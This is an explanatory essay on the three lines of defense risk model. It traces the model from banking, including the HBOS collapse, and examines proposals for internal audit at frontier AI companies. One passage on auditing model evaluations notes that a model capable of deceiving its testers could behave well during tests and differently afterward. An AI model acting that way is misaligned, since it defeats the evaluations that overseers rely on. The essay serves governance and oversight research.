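# Three lines of defense: applying an internal-audit risk model to AI companies

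## What the three lines are and where they come from

The three lines of defense is a model for dividing responsibility for managing risk within an organization. In the first line, the people who run an activity manage the risks it creates. In the second, another group within management helps them and challenges their decisions. In the third, internal auditors, who are outside management, examine the work of both groups and report to the board. Financial firms were already organizing themselves this way by 2003. The best-known description of the model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, which published it in 2013 and revised it in 2020 and 2026. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt the model.

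Large companies need such a model because they spread risk work over many specialists. The IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) lists compliance officers, quality inspectors and fraud investigators among them. Each may assume that a colleague is handling a particular risk, or two of them may run the same check. At worst, the IIA warned, the groups keep arguing over whose job a task is. Risk management frameworks help a company identify its risks, but in the IIA's view they offer little guidance on who should do what about them.

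### Actors, roles and relationships

The 2020 version has four actors: a governing body, management, internal audit and external assurance providers. A bank that lends to property developers illustrates what each one does.

The governing body oversees management and answers to the bank's stakeholders. In most companies it is the board of directors, which may work through audit and risk committees. The board decides how much risk the bank will accept to reach its goals, such as how large a loss on property loans it could bear. It then gives management the authority and money to run the business within that limit.

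Management holds both first and second line roles. The lending desk's officers and their managers are the first line. They sell the loans and are responsible for the risk that borrowers will not repay. The IIA also includes support staff such as human resources in the first line, because they help deliver the product.

The bank's risk department is the second line. It supports the lending desk with expertise, monitors its work, and challenges it. Its analysts might propose a limit on loans to any one developer, review the largest deals, and object when the desk's forecasts of property prices seem too optimistic. Other second-line staff work on narrower matters such as legal compliance or information security. The chief risk officer leads the second line's risk work and in some companies reports to the board as well as to the chief executive. The lending desk remains responsible for the risk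 of its loans, even those the risk department has reviewed.

The third line is internal audit, a unit inside the company that is independent of management. A lending desk that reviews its own files is therefore not doing internal audit, and neither is a risk department that tests the desk's controls. The bank's internal auditors might pull a sample of loan files, check whether the officers kept to the ceiling, and check whether the risk department noticed any breaches. They give the board assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement on whether risk management is adequate and effective. Managers and risk staff can also provide assurance, but the IIA ranks the internal auditors' assurance as the most objective because the auditors took no part in the decisions under review.

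That ranking depends on protections for the auditors. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit. It also approves the audit plan and budget, and meets with the chief audit executive without managers present. The auditors need free access to people and data. They make no management decisions and don't assess work they run or have recently run. If the bank's chief audit executive has taken over part of its compliance work, a qualified third party has to assess that part.

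External assurance providers, such as an outside audit firm, belong to none of the three lines. A bank engages them because the law requires it, or because the board or management wants an outside view in addition to the internal ones.

The board gives management authority and resources, and it oversees internal audit. Both report to the board. The chief audit executive does so directly, so a finding that embarrasses the executives does not have to pass through them. Management and internal audit also coordinate to avoid gaps and duplicated checks.

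The IIA has argued since 2013 that even a company with a good risk department needs internal auditors, because risk staff help shape management's decisions and so are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to. For example, an analyst who helped set the lending ceiling is badly placed to tell the board that it was wrong.

### Roles, not barriers

The three lines are roles that people hold, and they set out who is responsible for safeguards. If the bank's software blocks every loan above the ceiling, someone on the lending side has to keep the block running, someone in the risk department has to ask whether the ceiling is still right, and an auditor has to test whether the block works and whether anyone has been getting around it. Because of the word "defense", the three lines can be mistaken for layers of technical safeguards, which safety engineers often stack so that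 each one catches what the one before it missed. An AI company stacks safeguards in this way when it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the model's answers and monitors accounts for misuse.

In a footnote to the 2020 text, the IIA says that the lines do not represent parts of an organization chart and that their numbering does not imply a sequence, since all the roles operate at once. One team or person may hold both first and second line roles. Internal audit is the exception, because an auditor who also manages the risk loses the independence that defines the role.

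### From 2013 to 2026

The 2013 paper distinguished functions that own and manage risks, functions that oversee them, and functions that provide independent assurance. Its revision began in 2019. According to Compliance Week's *Comparing the IIA's new 'Three Lines Model' to the old one*, a working group of governance experts led it, drawing on a 30-member advisory group and public comments. The new text appeared in July 2020 as the Three Lines Model, with changes that went beyond the name. In its announcement, the IIA (2020) said it dropped the word "defense" because decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defense.

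| | 2013 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Second line | Oversees risk; the examples are departments, such as security, quality, inspection and compliance | Provides expertise, support, monitoring and challenge; the examples are aims, such as compliance with the law |
| Senior management | Stands above the lines, which serve it | Part of management, which holds the first and second line roles |
| Board | Outside the lines, which serve it | Still not a line, but an actor with a defined role |
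| Combining lines | For exceptional situations, especially in small organizations | First and second line roles may be blended or separate |
| Internal audit | Provides assurance | Provides assurance and advice |
| Outside auditors | Possible additional lines of defense, along with regulators | External assurance providers, in none of the lines |

The most important change in practice is that companies may now blend the first two lines. Eulerich (2021), in *The new three lines model for structuring corporate governance*, noted that the separation in the 2013 model had rarely matched real companies, and that smaller ones could not always afford a separate department for each function. Under the 2020 text, such a company can fill every role without creating a department for each. The drawback is that an outsider can no longer identify the lines from an organization chart.

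The IIA has revised the text twice since. The September 2024 edition only aligned the paper with the glossary of the IIA's new auditing standards. On July 8, 2026, the IIA replaced the paper with a Statement of Position, an official pronouncement of its global board, addressed primarily to company boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the statement as keeping the same core structure, with a longer treatment of accountability, independence and coordination. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), from the risk software vendor Protecht, similarly concludes that little of substance has changed since 2020. The account of the roles above therefore still holds.

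The governance writer Norman Marks reads the new version differently. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, he welcomed what he took to be a new definition of the second line as a source of expertise and support rather than an overseer, but that wording was already in the 2020 paper. His complaint that the definition is too broad is sounder. Finance departments and information security teams run their own processes and also advise and challenge others, so the definition leaves it unclear who belongs to the second line.

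Marks also recalls IIA leaders telling him that they meant the 2013 version only to explain where internal audit fits, not as a framework for companies to adopt. The 2013 text seems to contradict this, because it recommends that companies structure their risk and control processes in accordance with the model. In March 2026, the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an association of corporate secretaries and general counsel, commented on the draft of the latest revision and asked the IIA to make clear that the model is a conceptual framework, not a benchmark or an auditing checklist. The final text, as quoted in the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), describes integrated assurance, in which the lines pool their findings for the board, as "not a structural requirement."

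### Origins and spread

Nobody has established where the model came from. Schuett mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control, and presumes that it took shape around the turn of the millennium. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed something similar in 1999. The first explicit mention probably dates from 2003, either in a report by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the United Kingdom's financial regulator, or in a paper by Roman Kräussl. According to Protecht, the FSA observed that many firms had already adopted a "three lines of defence" approach.

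The familiar diagram came later, from two European federations, one of risk managers and one of internal auditors. In 2010 they included the model in guidance on a European Union company law directive. The IIA adapted their figure for its 2013 paper, and its international reach spread the model more widely.

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 gave regulators a reason to promote the three lines model. Failures of risk management had helped cause the crisis, and supervisors responded by paying more attention to chief risk officers and boards' risk committees. According to the Risk.net article *Three lines of defence model comes under attack*, the model was a key part of the Basel Committee's 2011 principles on operational risk. The committee referred to it again in its 2015 governance principles for banks. Schuett notes that many risk professionals first heard of the model in these years.

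Schuett relies on two surveys of how widely the model is used. The first, which Huibers reported in 2015, covered 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, and 75% said their organization followed the model as the IIA describes it. In the second, published in 2021, Bantleon and colleagues surveyed 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They found that 88% said they had implemented the model, including 96% of those at financial institutions.

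Both figures are probably too high. The surveys questioned internal auditors, so they largely missed organizations that lack a third line. The 2015 figure also excludes respondents who did not know the model. If one auditor in five had never heard of it and none of their employers used it, 75% of the rest would be only 60% of all respondents. The answers are self-reports from people whose unit owes part of its standing to the model, so they may overstate its use. The surveys better support the claim that the model is usual among organizations with internal auditors, especially in finance, than Schuett's broader conclusion that most listed companies have implemented it.

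### The proposal for AI companies

AI companies were not part of this history. In 2022, Schuett found no mention of the three lines model in the big technology companies' filings to the US securities regulator, although all of them seemed to have an internal audit function. He was then a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. He posted his paper as a preprint that December, and *AI & Society* published it in volume 40, issue 2 (2025). His separate article in *Risk Analysis* (2024) deals with internal audit alone.

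The paper starts from the uncertainty that the IIA described in 2013. In an AI company, it is often unclear whether responsibility for risk lies with the researchers and engineers, the lawyers and compliance staff, or a governance team. Schuett asks how AI companies could implement the three lines and to what extent doing so would reduce the risks from AI. He found little earlier work on either question. The consultancy PwC had briefly discussed the model in a blog post, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had suggested it, or something like it, in a playbook without explaining how to implement it.

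A bank manages credit risk largely to protect itself, since it bears the loss when a borrower defaults. Schuett is less interested in lawsuits or damage to a company's reputation than in harm to individuals and society, much of which would fall on people with no stake in the company. The IIA defines stakeholders as those whose interests an organization serves or affects, which can include the public. But it leaves the board to ensure that the company's objectives match the "prioritized interests" of those stakeholders, and a board that ranks the public low could have all three lines working properly and still accept risks that outsiders would refuse.

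## Assigning the three lines inside an AI company

### First line: the people who build the models

Schuett starts with the people closest to the risk. At a big technology company, the manager in charge of an AI product owns the risks it creates. If AI is only one component of the product, such as the speech model in a voice assistant, the person leading the work on that component owns the risks. At a research lab, the risk owners are research leads, the senior researchers who run individual projects.

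A research lead who owns a risk has to identify it, estimate how likely and harmful it is, and reduce it. Much of the estimate comes from model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. The team might reduce the risk by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, protecting its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft, or letting customers use it only through the company's servers. The first line also has to comply with the law and tell the board how much risk remains.

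From there, responsibility rises through the managers of broader areas, such as all reinforcement learning research, to an executive such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between two executives because that dilutes it. For example, if the chief scientific officer is responsible for testing a model and the chief technology officer for launching it, each could blame the other for a launch based on a poor test.

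### Second line: the chief risk officer's staff

Schuett would staff the second line mainly from the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. These teams draft policies, train engineers, track figures such as the number of incidents, and challenge the first line when its methods look weak. The chief risk officer is responsible for the risk management process, while the first-line executive remains responsible for the risks themselves. The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee.

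Most big technology companies already had risk teams when Schuett wrote, but those teams dealt mostly with threats to the business, such as lawsuits. He would expand their role to include AI risk rather than create a separate team, which could again leave it unclear who is responsible. Research labs usually had no risk team, so they would have to set one up or give the work to people in other teams. He noted one exception, OpenAI's Preparedness team, which deals with catastrophic risks from the company's most capable models.

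A legal team can belong to the first or second line. Lawyers responsible for the company's compliance with the law are in the first line. For example, they might have the authority to stop engineers from training on data that privacy law protects. Lawyers are in the second line if they only write an opinion and leave the decision to the engineers.

Schuett would mostly avoid giving second-line duties to safety, ethics and policy teams, even though they may seem the obvious people to challenge the first line. In his experience, these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, so a company would first have to persuade them that they are. His account of the first line also suggests that safety researchers would end up checking their own work, because they often build the safeguards they would have to assess.

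The drawback of his advice is a loss of expertise. Someone who has never run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, will struggle to tell a good one from a bad one. Many of the people who can judge these evaluations work in safety teams. A company could move a few of them onto the chief risk officer's staff to review tests that others run.

They would also need some distance from the executives who want to release the model. Chen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both the research and safety teams would take over the role. The IIA permits a company to blend the first two lines in this way, but a safety objection would then go first to someone who is also responsible for research.

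### Third line: auditors who report to the board

The chief audit executive reports to the board's audit committee, most of whose members are non-executive directors who work part-time and depend on executives for information. In Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023, later published in *Risk Analysis*), the chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is running, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report.

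Auditors gather their evidence by interviewing research leads, attending development meetings and reviewing documents. They can also commission a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its flaws. Schuett gives several reasons for them to look hard at model evaluations:

- The company may not have tested for some capabilities at all. Auditors could ask how it chose its tests and find out what other developers run.
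- Results from the laboratory may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use.
- The people who test a model during training are often the people who built it, and they may play down a worrying result. Auditors could sit in on the discussion and question the favorable readings.
- Most tests record only what a model does. A model capable of deceiving its testers could behave well during the test and differently afterward.

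Internal auditors could also check whether a company follows its frontier safety framework, its published policy on severe risks. Several developers promise in these frameworks to pause if their safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be so expensive that the staff involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Schuett adds the less usual duty of receiving reports from employees who fear retaliation for raising a concern with their managers.

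His advice on where to find auditors depends on the company. Big technology companies had internal audit teams but seldom used them to examine AI's harms to society, so he would add AI specialists to those teams. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to have no internal audit teams of their own when he wrote the first version of the article, *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023). Each company would have to create one, or at least give one person the job.

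His term for these labs, "medium-sized", no longer fits Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a Nasdaq listing in October 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had named it among three American companies that could go public that year at a valuation above $1 trillion.

Both companies have also started building internal audit functions. Anthropic's *Head of IT SOX*, an undated job posting from before the listing, mentions a head of internal audit and an audit committee. The job involves both designing and testing controls over financial reporting, a combination that internal auditors normally avoid. OpenAI is building its audit team "from the ground up". Its *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* role includes model governance and human oversight of AI, and its *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* role covers finance,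 operations and compliance.

None of the three postings mentions dangerous-capability evaluations. On this evidence, the two labs have become more like the big technology companies of 2022, which had auditors but rarely had them examine harm to the public.

### Four choices in building the third line

Schuett's *Risk Analysis* article does not specify how a developer should set up its audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options for what to audit, who should do it, how often, and with what access. It draws on auditing standards and other industries' experience, and has no data on how internal audit has worked at AI companies.

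Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. An audit of the model checks, for example, whether evaluations detect dangerous capabilities and whether filters block harmful answers. It gives the most direct evidence, but that evidence goes out of date fastest because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards. The work also requires scarce specialists and can delay a release.

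An audit of the systems around a model examines, for example, who can access the model before release, how well the company protects its weights, and how the company responds to incidents. Experienced IT auditors already have many of the skills needed, and their findings stay valid longer than findings about the model itself. Such an audit can establish whether the company would notice a user getting past the model's safeguards, but not how often users succeed.

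A governance audit examines who may approve a release and whether warnings reach the board. It is the cheapest type of audit and its findings stay valid longest, but good procedures on paper can hide technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers exploited. Auditing at all three levels would make such a mismatch easier to spot, but would cost the most.

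Either an in-house team or an outside firm can do the internal audit. An in-house team knows the company well and can see sensitive material without taking it outside. However, outsiders may doubt its independence, and recruits from the safety teams may end up auditing safeguards they recently helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works in practice, requires the company to share sensitive information externally, and may want to sell the company other services.

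Gomez and colleagues favor a shared arrangement in which the company employs its own chief audit executive, who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. This lets the company keep the most sensitive material with its internal staff, but it requires more coordination and makes confusion over who is responsible for a finding more likely. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

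Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. An AI company with a major release every 110 days, a figure that Gomez and colleagues take from the research group Epoch AI's 2024 data, would make about three releases in that time (365 ÷ 110 ≈ 3.3). If auditors approved the evaluation process behind one model in January, the company would release three more before they returned. At one release every 60 days, it would release six.

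More frequent audits take engineers and safety staff away from their work. The paper's sample audit plan allots 100 days to one evaluation of cyberattack capabilities. If those are working days for one auditor, the evaluation would take 20 weeks, which is longer than the gap between releases. Four auditors could finish in five weeks if the work could be divided evenly.

Gomez and colleagues would vary how often audits happen. Annual audits suit governance and stable systems, while the riskiest areas may need a second audit within the year, especially after an incident. A rapid review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks but gives the board only limited assurance. Software can check some controls continuously, such as the logs of who has used an unreleased model, but it is expensive to build and someone has to check it too. Revising the audit plan costs much less than doing more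 audits, so they recommend at least updating it during the year.

**With what access.** The IIA expects internal auditors to see everything they need. At an AI company that could include the model's weights, and each additional person with access to them increases the risk of theft. The paper distinguishes four kinds of information:

| Information | Examples | What auditors lose without it | Security risk |
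|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes, policies | A reliable picture of who is responsible for what | Low |
| Procedural | Evaluation methods, system documentation | The ability to judge the design of a safeguard | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Evidence of whether staff follow the procedures | Medium to high |
| Technical | Weights, logs, evaluation results | Direct evidence of how models and safeguards behave | Highest |

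Documents alone can mislead auditors. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of actual practice found that staff systematically failed to follow them. Technical access can be partial. For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, limited access for a fixed period to the internal reasoning of two models. If a company refuses even that much, Gomez and colleagues want its auditors to tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance, and why.

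### Where internal audit falls short

Even a well-designed audit team slows a company down. Schuett gives the example of GPT-4. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before releasing it. He thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessment methods. If the flaws were serious, the board might have ordered an investigation and had the tests repeated, delaying the release by weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would be in society's interest and possibly the company's, since a rushed release can be costly. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

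Reporting to the board protects auditors from executives' direct orders, but executives often find informal ways to win them over. A board that defers to the chief executive offers little protection. Schuett therefore also wants outside auditors and independent red teams.

The third limit is that auditors must be both able and willing to find fault. Few people know both AI and auditing, and when Schuett wrote there was no established method for auditing frontier AI. He suggests hiring some professional auditors and teaching them about AI, and training some AI governance specialists to audit. In the earlier version of the article, he also lists the cost of setting up and maintaining a team. His conclusion that none of this outweighs the benefits is a judgment, because no frontier developer then seemed to have an internal audit team to study.

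### A disputed test before a release

An invented case shows how the lines would work together. A frontier AI developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Under its frontier safety framework, a model that can complete at least half of a set of simulated network break-ins needs stronger safeguards before release. The research lead's team tests the model on 40 break-ins, and it completes 14, or 35%. The research lead reports that the model is below the threshold, and the product team prepares to release it.

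An analyst on the chief risk officer's staff notices that the testers stopped every attempt after an hour. She gives the model a day for each of ten randomly chosen tasks, and it completes six. The result is worrying but far from conclusive, since a model with a true success rate of 35% would complete at least six by luck about 10% of the time. She asks for a rerun of all 40 tasks with the longer limit, which would take five weeks. The research lead refuses to delay the release on the basis of ten tasks.

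The first line decides whether to ship, and in this company that means the chief technology officer, who owns the risk. The research lead takes the case for shipping to him through the ordinary management chain. The analyst reports her doubts to the chief risk officer, who puts them in writing to the chief technology officer, who can still ship. The three lines model lets the second line challenge a decision but not veto it, although a company could add a veto to its framework.

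If the chief technology officer decides to ship, the chief risk officer can still take the objection to the chief executive, who can overrule the decision, or directly to the board's risk committee, so that the directors hear it firsthand. The board can then order the company to wait for the rerun. If neither the chief executive nor the board steps in, the release goes ahead and the chief technology officer answers for the consequences.

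Internal audit does not decide whether to release the model, because its auditors would later have to assess their own decision. The chief audit executive might learn of the dispute from the chief risk officer, or from an engineer who tells the auditors in confidence. The auditors would find out why the testers chose a one-hour limit, whether the framework calls for a rerun, and whether the directors saw both results. The chief audit executive would then report the answers to the audit committee. If the chief executive had pressed the chief risk officer to drop the objection, that report might be the only way the directors learned about the second test.

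Even a rapid review would take six to eight weeks, so it would finish too late unless the board postponed the release. An earlier audit would have been more useful. If the auditors had examined the break-in tests before this model was ready, they might have found the time limit themselves, and the company could have corrected it before anyone was committed to a release date.

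## How the three lines fail, and whether they reduce risk

Many British banks adopted the three lines with their regulators' encouragement, and their controls failed anyway. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security." It found that responsibilities had blurred and that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in revenue.

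### Weaknesses within each line

Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, examined how the three lines themselves may have contributed to several banking scandals. They began with pay, because banks rewarded first-line staff mainly for revenue even though those staff were also supposed to control risks. At the Swiss bank UBS, traders built up large positions in US mortgage securities before the financial crisis, while reports to top management understated the exposure.

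A company probably has this problem if it pays staff for growth and nobody loses a bonus for breaking a limit. Arndorfer and Minto suggest keeping bonuses small and paying none until staff have met a control target. They don't say what a bank should pay a trader who respects every limit and earns nothing. An AI company would face the same question about a research lead who delays a launch to repeat a test.

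The second line can be too close to the first. Risk staff may report to the board on paper but deal with senior managers every day, and over time they may come to see risks as the risk-takers do. It is a bad sign if their bonuses depend on the business they check, or if the first line assesses their performance. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted banks to get the non-executive directors' agreement before dismissing or disciplining a chief risk officer. It also warned that compliance staff who help develop a product may later struggle to control it independently. The IIA's decision in 2020 to let companies blend the first two lines is hard to reconcile with that warning.

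Even independent risk staff may lack the skill to challenge the first line. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, hid unauthorized positions for more than a year. The bank's back office and risk departments noticed irregularities and questioned him several times, but he lied and nobody pressed him hard enough. The warning sign is that staff close a query after hearing only the explanation of the person they are questioning. Better pay and seniority for risk staff would help, although Arndorfer and Minto doubt that banks have worked out how to attract skilled people away from the first line.

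The fourth weakness Arndorfer and Minto identify is that internal auditors don't understand the business. Auditors decide what to examine from a yearly risk assessment, so a poor assessment leads them to examine the wrong things. The obvious sign is an audit plan that omits the company's largest risks. Arndorfer and Minto would correct this by drawing on external auditors' expertise. In their example, however, the problem was delay. UBS's auditors reviewed the desk that traded mortgage securities and found weaknesses, but took months to finish the report. Telling the board about serious findings before the report was final would have helped more than extra expertise.

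### Weaknesses between the lines

Other critics worry that each line will rely on the others to catch problems. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018): "when there are several people in charge—no one really is." An engineer may test less carefully because the risk team will check the work, while the risk team may count on the auditors. A company can check for this by asking each team who tests a particular safeguard and comparing the answers.

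The usual remedy is to make one named person responsible. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards proposed this for senior bankers. In *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, the Bank of England agreed that executives may delegate tasks but remain responsible for them.

The lines also cost money and slow decisions down. According to the Risk.net article *The three lines of defence*, banks that placed risk controllers inside the first line found it expensive and ended up with a top-heavy first line. Several, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander, have since revised their arrangements. A company has taken the model too far when its risk staff spend their time documenting decisions they never influence. It can cut duplicate checks, but Schuett would keep them for catastrophic risks, where a gap in the checks is worse than wasted work.

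Finally, the second line may not realize that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it, a problem Schuett takes from Zhivitskaya (2015). If every figure in a risk report comes from the team under review, the risk staff probably have this problem. They need direct access to the underlying records. In the invented dispute over break-in tests, the analyst could question the 35% result only because she could see how long each attempt had run.

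Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but thinks none of them discredits the model as a whole. The British bank HBOS is a hard test of that view because it had most of the problems the critics describe at the same time.

### HBOS: a good design that failed

HBOS, formed by the 2001 merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, was nearly unable to pay its debts when it sought emergency funding from the Bank of England on October 1, 2008. Bad lending was a large part of the trouble. In the UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013), the commission's chairman said that losses in three divisions would have made the bank insolvent whatever its funding.

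The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which replaced the FSA as bank regulators, examined the collapse in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015) and judged that the bank's three lines "appeared appropriately designed." The accountancy firm PwC had endorsed the design in 2004 but warned that it would work only if the central risk staff were rigorous and had "teeth."

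The most serious gap concerned the quality of loans:

- **First line.** The heads of the corporate and international divisions in practice signed off large loans in each other's division.
- **Second line.** The central risk department looked at a sample of loans after approval, and tested only whether staff had followed the approval process.
- **Third line.** Internal audit did not assess credit decisions, because it believed that the expertise lay with the risk department or the business.

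So nobody independent of the lending divisions was checking whether the loans were good. The bank also did not regularly revalue the property that secured them. When it revalued the property behind one portfolio in early 2008, the share of lending that exceeded the property's value rose from 4% to 14%.

The risk department was in a weak position to object. Three people without a background in risk led it in three years, and the bank's three most senior risk specialists had left by the end of 2005. Risk staff inside the divisions had their pay tied to their divisions' performance. The central department had no veto, and its first director told the commission that the role was one of influence rather than authority.

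In 2006, HBOS's internal auditors reported uncertainty about "who does what and why," and an internal review in 2008 still called for clearer roles. The audit committee received reports that rated a major regulatory project "red" for eight months in a row, but its minutes record no real complaint.

The FCA and PRA attribute the collapse only partly to the three lines. They hold the board ultimately responsible for a strategy of rapid growth, and they also point to the bank's dependence on wholesale funding and to the wider crisis. Stronger checks might not have saved the bank. Still, the case weakens the common argument that the model works when companies implement it properly, which can't be tested if every failure counts as bad implementation. An outside firm had approved HBOS's design, but the board could learn little from that approval about whether anyone was checking the loans.

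### What independence is worth

Each line at HBOS left the quality of loans to somebody else. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such dependence can matter. Suppose each line misses 20% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of flaws, or 8 in every 1,000, compared with 200 in every 1,000 if they all miss the same ones.

Suppose the first line still misses 20%, but each later line misses 60% of what the line before it missed. All three miss 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.2%, or 72 in every 1,000. That is nine times the first company's 8 in 1,000, although the two companies would have identical organization charts.

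The second assumption is closer to how reviews usually work. A flaw that a test's designers missed is harder to spot than the average flaw, and a reviewer who relies on their write-up is likely to miss it for the same reason. Reviewers are less likely to miss the same flaws if they work from raw records, use different methods and report to different people.

### Would more lines help?

Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line for banks, made up of external auditors and banking supervisors. Both would remain outside the bank but exchange information with its internal auditors under agreed rules. A supervisor could learn early about a weakness the internal auditors had found, and an external auditor could learn what worried the supervisor. Arndorfer and Minto admit that information might flow badly, confidential facts about other banks might leak, and extra disclosure rules might lead the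 participants to behave worse.

Two other schemes have five lines. Leech and Hanlon (2016) describe "five lines of assurance," which gives the chief executive and the board a larger role in managing risk. *Beyond the three lines of defense* (Vousinas, 2021) proposes "five lines of defense" for financial institutions, which keeps the original three and includes external audit as one of the two new lines.

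According to Schuett, Davies and Zhivitskaya object that more lines would overcomplicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators want to restructure. The HBOS case suggests a stronger objection, that a supervisor adds little to a bank's controls if it takes the bank's word for them. HBOS already had a supervisor, the FSA, and an external auditor, KPMG. But the FSA relied too heavily on the bank's own control staff to find problems, and KPMG told the FSA that the bank's governance was good, though KPMG had concerns about the corporate division.

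Extending the invented example shows the trade-off:

| Arrangement | Flaws per 1,000 that every line misses |
|---|---|
| Three lines, each later one missing 60% of what reaches it | 72 |
| The same, plus a fourth line that also misses 60% | 43 |
| Three lines, with internal audit missing 30% instead of 60% | 36 |
| Four lines, with the first line growing careless and missing 35% | 76 |

On these numbers, making internal audit more independent reduces risk more than adding a fourth line. If the fourth line makes the first complacent, the company is slightly worse off than with three. A fourth line could do better with real miss rates, especially if outsiders see things that insiders cannot. But that benefit would come from what the outsiders examine, and the IIA's model already includes them as external assurance providers.

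### Schuett's case for AI companies

Schuett gives three reasons to expect the model to reduce harm from AI, but acknowledges that they are based on plausibility rather than data. The first is that the model would close gaps in coverage that arise when it is unclear who is responsible for a risk. Assigning every risk to an owner and having auditors look for omissions should reveal some of these gaps.

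Such gaps may be rare or minor. Schuett points to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, which includes incidents rated moderate or severe, but he concedes that no public data show how many of them resulted from gaps in responsibility. He also argues that a company needs both the model and capable, willing staff, in response to the objection that the staff matter more. The HBOS case supports him, but it also shows that a company can find a gap without closing it. HBOS's auditors reported the confusion over roles two years before the bank failed.

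Schuett's second argument is that auditors would expose practices that seem sound but do not work. He considers this one of the best reasons to adopt the three lines model. One objection is that companies already take great care when the stakes are high, as when they assess a new AI model before release. Schuett answers that careful people still make mistakes and overlook deliberate attempts to get around a safeguard. He cites Anthropic's 2023 account of the difficulties it had evaluating its models.

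Companies might also say that some of their staff already do this work. He thinks those people have other main duties and lack an auditor's independence from management. This argument is stronger than the one about gaps because it depends on a specific activity, testing whether controls work. The argument fails if auditors exclude the hardest judgments from their scope, as they did at HBOS.

Schuett's third argument is that internal auditors would give the board, which can replace the chief executive, information that does not come from executives. Outside auditors could do some of this, but he notes that they usually examine the company only at a single point in time.

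The more damaging objection is that internal auditors often intervene too late or side with management. Schuett cites Roussy and Rodrigue (2018), an exploratory study of how chief audit executives present themselves to audit committees. If auditors shape their reports to make a good impression, directors will not learn what they need to know, even when auditors report to them directly. At HBOS, one former director recalled that both the risk department and internal audit had described the corporate division as steadily improving until early 2008. Schuett answers that the problem lies in how companies set up internal audit and whom they hire. This is plausible, but it means the benefit depends on companies getting those choices right.

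### What researchers have measured

Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, keeps boards informed or improves compliance with risk rules. His published article, which cites work from late 2023, still reaches that conclusion. Practitioners' opinions are easier to find. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for wholesale financial markets, calls the model "a force for good" but lists many ways it goes wrong. Its remedies are untested suggestions from market participants and regulators.

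The research that does exist mostly covers internal audit or measures something other than risk:

| Study | Design | Outcome | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcello and colleagues (2020) | Survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany, comparing audited and unaudited units of the same company | Managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk | Perceived risk, and internal audit only |
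| Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi (2022) | Study of large Danish firms' lines of defense practices and strategy-making | Financial performance | Profit is a poor guide to harm prevented |

The German study benefits from comparing units within one company, which removes differences between companies. But an audit can reassure managers without making anything safer, so a fall in perceived risk is weak evidence of a fall in actual risk. Other studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger internal controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud. These outcomes are closer to what an AI company would want, but they aren't evidence that the second line adds anything or that the three lines work better together.

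History does not show whether the three lines reduce risk. Banks with three lines failed, but they might have failed sooner without them. The model's popularity is equally ambiguous evidence, because companies may keep it out of habit or because regulators expect it. Better evidence will be hard to get, because researchers cannot randomly assign companies to adopt the model, and companies implement it so differently that comparisons mean little.

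The findings on fraud and financial controls probably transfer least well to AI. An auditor can check a payment against an invoice but has nothing equally reliable to check a dangerous-capability evaluation against. Banks also learn from frequent small losses, while an AI company may have few warnings before a severe loss. Schuett adds that AI companies are unusually focused on research and that their products create a wider range of risks.

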